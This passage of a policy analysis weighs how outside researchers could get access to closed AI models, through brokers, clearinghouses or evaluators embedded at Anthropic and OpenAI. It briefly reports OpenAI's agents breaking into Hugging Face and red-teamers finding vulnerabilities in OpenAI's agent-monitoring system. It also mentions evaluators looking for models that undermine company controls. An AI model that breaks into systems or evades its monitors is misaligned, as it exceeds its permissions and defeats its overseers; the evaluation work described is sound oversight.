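A mixed board brings in people with different interests, but it takes up a lot of their time. The Task Force's four boards would have needed between 24 and 32 members. Developers' representatives would bring expertise that academics lack, but they would hear about their competitors' security problems. They could advise on general rules and leave the room when the board discusses a particular company or project.

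A fixed-term agreement would stop a developer from withdrawing its model partway through a study that could embarrass it. With a two-year term and an exception for emergencies, most year-long projects could finish. However, fewer developers might sign, and those that did might offer older models. The intermediary could also stagger the end dates of its agreements, so that it never has to renegotiate with every developer at once after a controversial result.

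Publishing refusals and the results of appeals would make favouritism easier to spot. But a list of refused projects could reveal an applicant's idea to rivals, or cast suspicion on a team because a reviewer doubted its security. The intermediary could instead publish the number of refusals by reason and by developer, and add details only with the applicant's consent.

Offering models from several developers makes it harder for any one developer to threaten a broker's whole service, but each model requires its own contract and engineering work. It also doesn't help a team that wants to know whether one particular model misleads its users, because the team still depends on that model's developer for access.

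An outside audit can catch problems that staff have learned to ignore. The auditor would need to see the logs, which contain researchers' private test questions, and keep them secret. The Task Force sensibly gave the job of hiring the auditor to the federal office that oversees NAIRR instead of the operator. But that office would have helped to choose the operator, so it might not welcome a bad report.

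Better measurement is probably the cheapest remedy. The NSF call suggests counting users, students, patents, start-ups and publications, but none of these counts would show whether critical projects wait longer than others. The center could also measure how long projects wait before real use, as Lavinda proposes, and compare the waits for projects that examine a supplier's own model with those for projects that only use it. Its plan for collecting such figures is due six months after the award.

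Small numbers limit what these figures can show. Suppose 20 teams a year ask to examine a supplier's model and 20 ask to use it for something else. If the intermediary refuses six of the first group (30%) and four of the second (20%), the difference could easily be due to chance, so an auditor would have to read the written reasons for all ten refusals.

None of these remedies gives much protection against the state. The Task Force wanted several agencies to steer NAIRR so that one agency's mission wouldn't dominate, but those agencies all answer to the same president. A law that set out NAIRR's purpose and protected its users' right to publish would be harder for a new administration to change, but Congress could use the same law to impose its own priorities. Hurel favours shared, published standards for access across companies and governments, which developers and intermediaries could cite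 when officials make unusual demands. She concedes that standards bodies often move more slowly than governments, and suggests agreeing first on what must be disclosed and what triggers a review.

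## Why developers would or would not use an intermediary

Each developer decides whether to supply a closed model, so an intermediary with fair rules, secure machines and steady funding may still have none to offer. A developer can instead refuse outsiders altogether or run its own access programme. Several already run such programmes, and since September 2026 two of them have promised a few outsiders much deeper access without a broker.

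### Six terms in the choice

A developer could compare its options by adding up what it gains from outside research and subtracting what it loses:

value = R + C + L − S − pD − F

- R is research value, such as flaws that outsiders find before attackers do.
- C is credibility, or what it is worth to the developer that other people believe its safety claims.
- L is legal credit, which the developer earns if the access counts towards a legal duty or an official commitment.
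- S is the cost of staff time.
- pD is the expected loss from a leak, the probability *p* times the damage *D*.
- F is the loss of control over findings, meaning the cost of results that the developer would rather have delayed or kept to itself.

Charnock and colleagues expect deeper access to catch dangers that in-house tests miss and to increase trust in the results, but also to raise the risk of leaks and take up staff time.

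All the figures in the table are invented. They are in millions of dollars a year, for a project like request (b), in which researchers read and alter a closed model's activations. The intermediary has two columns because it could be a neutral host, which holds a copy of the weights, or a clearinghouse, which vets the teams and leaves the weights with the developer. A leak costs $300 million in every case. The chance of a leak each year is 0.1% if the developer keeps the weights and 1% if a host has a copy.

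| Invented figures | No access | Own programme | Neutral host | Clearinghouse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research value | 0 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Credibility | 0 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Legal credit | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Staff time | 0 | −1.0 | −0.5 | −0.9 |
| Expected loss from a leak | 0 | −0.3 | −3.0 | −0.3 |
| Loss of control over findings | 0 | −0.2 | −1.0 | −1.0 |
| **Total** | **0** | **1.0** | **−0.5** | **1.8** |

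The neutral host's total is 1.5 lower than that of the developer's own programme. The host would score higher if the probability of a leak fell below 0.5%, if its credibility were worth more than 3.0, or if it alone earned more than 1.5 in legal credit. Saving staff time could not make up the difference, because the host's total would only reach zero even if it took up no staff time. Giving the developer full control over findings would raise the total to 0.5, which is still too low, and would presumably destroy the host's credibility.

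The clearinghouse scores highest, but no developer has set one up, which should raise doubts about the figures. This may be partly because nobody has yet built one for developers to join. But the clearinghouse would also lose its lead if it added less than 0.2 in credibility instead of 1.0, or if losing control of findings subtracted more than 1.8.

Control could plausibly be worth that much. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that Anthropic is seeking a valuation of $2 trillion when it goes public. A finding that lowered that valuation by 0.01% would cost the owners $200 million, so a 1% chance of such a finding each year is an expected loss of $2 million a year. Investors might also pay more for a company whose safety claims outsiders have checked, so a high valuation could make credibility worth more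 too.

### The programmes developers run themselves

Of the ten routes that Lavinda examined, Anthropic runs four and OpenAI runs two. Five of these six give out credits or seats, and the sixth, Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program, gives a mixture. Anthropic has also announced 10,000 free or discounted seats for verified scientific groups. A seat costs a developer little, may win a future customer and lets a researcher see only what a paying user can see. The expected loss from a leak is close to zero, but a seat also gives almost no help with request (b).

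The life sciences programme competes more directly with a clearinghouse, because the developer does the vetting itself. Approval normally lasts 365 days, or about 182 for high-risk work. OpenAI and Anthropic also have verification schemes for cybersecurity researchers whose requests their models would otherwise refuse. A developer that has already built these checks for customers may see little reason to pay someone else to repeat them for academics.

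Lavinda's count covers only routes with public terms, most of them American. It leaves out private arrangements, which may offer the deepest access, and gives a programme with thousands of seats the same weight as a small university scheme, so its figure of six out of ten doesn't measure market share.

### Evaluators with desks at Anthropic

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI companies must improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. As a first step, he committed Anthropic to admitting "embedded" evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company with employee-like access. The Indian Express's *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* describes their job as checking whether the company follows its stated safety practices, reporting incidents, and helping to assess both its finished models and how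 it trains them.

Under the pledge of 12 September, evaluators would get desks, badges, company laptops and direct access to staff, and would publish without Anthropic's editorial control, according to Infobae. The company could remove sensitive information but not a finding that merely made it look bad. Amodei compared the arrangement to bank supervision, in which a regulator's examiners work alongside the bank's employees. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called employee-like access a good idea and said OpenAI would adopt it too, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

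Anthropic announced the first arrangement on 15 October, with the non-profit evaluator METR. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters report, says six METR employees have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessors. They can't access customer data, legally privileged material or the models' architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and practices, but it can require redactions in narrowly defined categories. METR can publicly question a redaction without revealing what was removed.

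Most outsiders will get less than METR. Anthropic is developing three tiers:

| Tier | Access | Publication | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | For narrow investigations | Needs Anthropic's approval | SecureBio, on chemical and biological weapons |
| Second | More information | No approval needed, but Anthropic can redact | None named |
| Third | Like an employee's | Similar to the second tier | METR |

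*Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), by the evaluator Apollo Research, argues that evaluators working inside a company can catch risks that remote testing misses. A company may use a dangerous model internally long before releasing it, and the risk also depends on the procedures around the model, such as whether monitoring covers every internal use. Apollo argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the problem behind the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. A neutral host would miss such problems too, because it would hold a copy of the weights but see nothing of the company's procedures.

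Embedding makes the developer's own programme more credible while keeping the weights in-house. If it added 0.8 to credibility and 0.4 to the loss of control in the invented figures, the programme's total would rise from 1.0 to 1.4, and the clearinghouse's lead would halve.

But embedding doesn't give the detector team what it needs. Anthropic has admitted six people from an organisation it chose to examine the company's own safety. METR's staff might be able to run the team's probe, but the published terms don't provide for outside researchers' projects.

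### OpenAI's narrower version

OpenAI signed its agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of partners but argues that the terms fall short of Altman's pledge. He notes that OpenAI presented the agreements as part of its commitments under the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement between AI companies and the Trump administration, and did not mention the pledge.

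Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will work inside OpenAI for four months, looking for signs that models try to undermine the company's controls. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, which relays a TechCrunch report, sets out the limits on what the team can see.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
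|---|---|---|
| Duration | Ongoing, under the September pledge | Four months |
| Scope | Internal systems in general, with named exceptions | Agreed claims, models and periods |
| Talking to staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information | Only employees OpenAI has authorised, though Apollo can suggest names |
| Reasons for withholding information | Narrow categories fixed in advance | Technical difficulty, security or intellectual property |
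| Publication | No veto, but some redactions | Apollo's own conclusions, but OpenAI can limit the evidence |

The last limit could matter a great deal, because readers can't check a conclusion without the evidence behind it. According to Mowshowitz, Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. Apollo secured the right to explain publicly how these limits affected its work. Neither company may hide a finding just because it is unfavourable.

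The other agreements vary. METR will examine misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run so far of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, and can set its own priorities within the agreed limits. Goodfire's main audience will be OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks the work looks much like contracting. In late September, Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) had warned that embedding might achieve little if evaluators lacked access or if their findings had little influence on companies' decisions. Apollo has partly solved the access problem at OpenAI, but its pilot is too new to show whether its findings will influence the company's decisions.

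### What keeps developers away

Developers' fear of leaks shows in how they have let other institutions handle closed weights. Google's enclave trial used a small model, which limited the damage a leak could do, and OpenAI sent o3 to guarded machines at Los Alamos, which made theft less likely. Hurel and colleagues describe the result as a stalemate in which developers restrict access for security reasons and evaluators lack the information to do their work well.

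A neutral host could start with a less valuable model. If a leak would cost $100 million instead of $300 million, the host's total in this invented example would rise to 1.5, compared with 1.2 for the developer's own programme with the same model. The host would then be the better choice, provided that research on the less valuable model is worth as much as research on the more valuable one, which it may not be.

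Control over findings seems to matter to developers just as much. Reuters reported in October that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish because they worried about trade secrets. A person familiar with the talks told Reuters that information a company considers crucial intellectual property can also be relevant to judging a model's risks (NDTV carries the report). A broker would face the same argument over every paper, with many more authors.

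Experience so far suggests that developers tolerate criticism. The evaluator METR concluded in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic still gave METR its deepest access in October. According to METR, one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents and found new vulnerabilities. OpenAI signed another agreement with METR less than a month after METR published that work.

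Competing developers have also accepted the same outsider at the same time. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. METR stated that, except where the report noted otherwise, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. The pilot is the best evidence that developers might share a broker, but METR had worked with some of them for years, and they might be more cautious about a doctoral student they had never met.

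An intermediary that knows several developers' secrets can pass them on without meaning to. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic withholds its models' architecture from METR's team for this reason. METR separates the team so strictly that even its researchers on other projects with Anthropic can't see the team's work. A broker could separate its staff in the same way, but it would then need different people for each developer and lose much of the efficiency of serving several.

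Charnock and colleagues note that a developer's employees who know how to build safeguards for outside access may not have time to do it, and that long evaluations can delay a release. They suggest that developers appoint one person to deal with outsiders and follow common standards to reduce negotiation. Most academic studies could avoid delaying a release by using models already on sale.

### What governments offer in return

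OpenAI and Anthropic signed testing agreements in 2024 with the US institute now called CAISI. OpenAI's CEO, Sam Altman, said at the time that it was important for this to happen "at the national level", according to SC Media's *OpenAI, Anthropic to give model access to NIST's AI Safety Institute*. He didn't give his reasons, but California was then considering its own AI safety bill, and a company might well prefer one national tester to many state ones. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark cited the institute's expertise, according to FedScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic enter AI agreements with US AI Safety Institute*.

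A university could match some of a government institute's expertise, but it has no classified knowledge of weapons and cyberattacks and can't offer developers goodwill with policymakers. Other countries may also recognize a government's test. Britain's institute tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release and shared the results with its American counterpart.

Developers also give up less control to institutes than to academics. Under the 2024 agreements, institutes would give the companies feedback on making their models safer, while academics mainly produce public papers. A developer that works with an institute therefore gets some political or legal credit and gives up little control. A research broker can offer almost no such credit, and nearly all the researchers it sends will want to publish.

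A broker with a public mandate could narrow the difference. If NSF ran a clearinghouse as part of NAIRR, joining it would please at least one part of the government. But NSF doesn't regulate AI companies, and a developer that already has an agreement with CAISI might feel it has done enough.

### Negotiating through personal contacts

Developers rarely publish their agreements with outsiders, so the comments on a mid-2026 forum post, *Model access for third-parties*, are a useful if informal source. The post argues that company employees will soon have much better models than outside safety researchers, and that closing this gap should be a priority over the next 6 to 12 months. It is mostly about using models to speed up research. One commenter points out that people who study models need other things, such as fine-tuning and access to internals, and considers these about as important.

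Access used to depend on whom a researcher knew. A commenter recalls that around 2023, researchers could send a Slack message to get the base version of GPT-4, which had not been trained to act as a helpful assistant. Another says that unreleased models have become harder to get and may now require government approval. A broker would give researchers without contacts a fairer chance than personal favours do. But some requests may succeed only because sympathetic employees help, and a broker's standard form might not reach those employees.

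Outsiders who get access often keep quiet about it. A METR employee wrote that METR had publicly described its level of access only for models whose evaluations it had published. One commenter defended this kind of silence, arguing that other organisations would otherwise badger the developer for the same access. Another replied that a developer could easily refuse or ignore such requests.

When a developer doesn't publicly answer a request for access, the next applicant has no precedent to cite. A clearinghouse that published developers' answers would provide precedents, but it would also make developers more hesitant to grant anything for the first time, since every later applicant could ask for the same.

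### What could bring developers in

Sharing the work of vetting is an obvious reason for developers to use an intermediary, but a weak one. In the earlier example of a team that wanted deep access from three developers, a clearinghouse saved 17% of the work, and only if the developers accepted its checks. Developers that have already built their own verification schemes would save even less.

Technical changes may help more. A commenter on *Model access for third-parties* expects AI companies to rely less on trusting their employees, and so to build fine-tuning tools and other interfaces that are safe even if an adversary uses them. These tools would also make outside access cheaper and safer. They would suit a clearinghouse because the developer would keep the weights, but they would also make it cheaper for the developer to run its own programme.

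A broker could protect a developer from accusations of favouritism. Experts quoted in the Reuters report worry about evaluators' independence because Anthropic and OpenAI choose who carries out the reviews. A developer that admitted every team a broker approved could say it hadn't chosen them. Critics would then ask who chose the broker. A developer could also get part of the same benefit without a broker, by publishing its criteria and drawing lots among qualified applicants. Still, an intermediary could help a developer most with credibility, because nobody can vouch for their own impartiality. Amodei concedes that in Anthropic's reports "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*).

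Developers may also want to practise for compulsory audits. In June 2026 Amodei called for mandatory testing by qualified third parties in cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a cold war playbook*. The logs, access tiers and secure interfaces built for a broker would be useful in such tests. But embedded evaluation prepares developers better, since it resembles an audit more closely than a university team's open-ended project does.

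### What a legal duty would change

A law requiring outside access would make refusal expensive, but it might not help intermediaries. Suppose the penalty for giving no access were worth $5 million a year in the invented figures. Even a neutral host, at −0.5, would then be much better for the developer than refusing. But if the developer's own programme also satisfied the law, it would avoid the same penalty and still be better than the host by 1.5.

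OpenAI responded to the voluntary White House Accord by choosing four assessors and negotiating the terms itself. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company as saying that it had agreed to independent assessments of its safety controls and that the November agreements support this commitment. A loosely worded law could also let developers choose their own assessors and negotiate the terms.

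A law would favour an intermediary only if it specified who grants the access. On the invented figures, a developer would do best with the neutral host if the law counted only access through an independent body, and if having its access count was worth more than $1.5 million a year to the developer. Lawmakers could also let a public body assign evaluators to companies. This would address the criticism that developers pick their own examiners, and nobody would have to move the model weights.

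A government could instead reduce the developer's risk by agreeing to cover half the loss from a leak at an approved host. The host's expected loss would then fall from 3.0 to 1.5, and its total would equal that of the developer's own programme. Taxpayers might have to pay $150 million, so they would have a strong interest in the host's security.

The law would also need to cover researchers. Amodei returned to the subject in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which proposes principles for AI legislation, and his June proposal was for qualified testers to test for specified dangers. A law like this could require a developer to give access to someone testing its model on biological weapons, but the developer could still refuse researchers studying whether the model recognises false statements.
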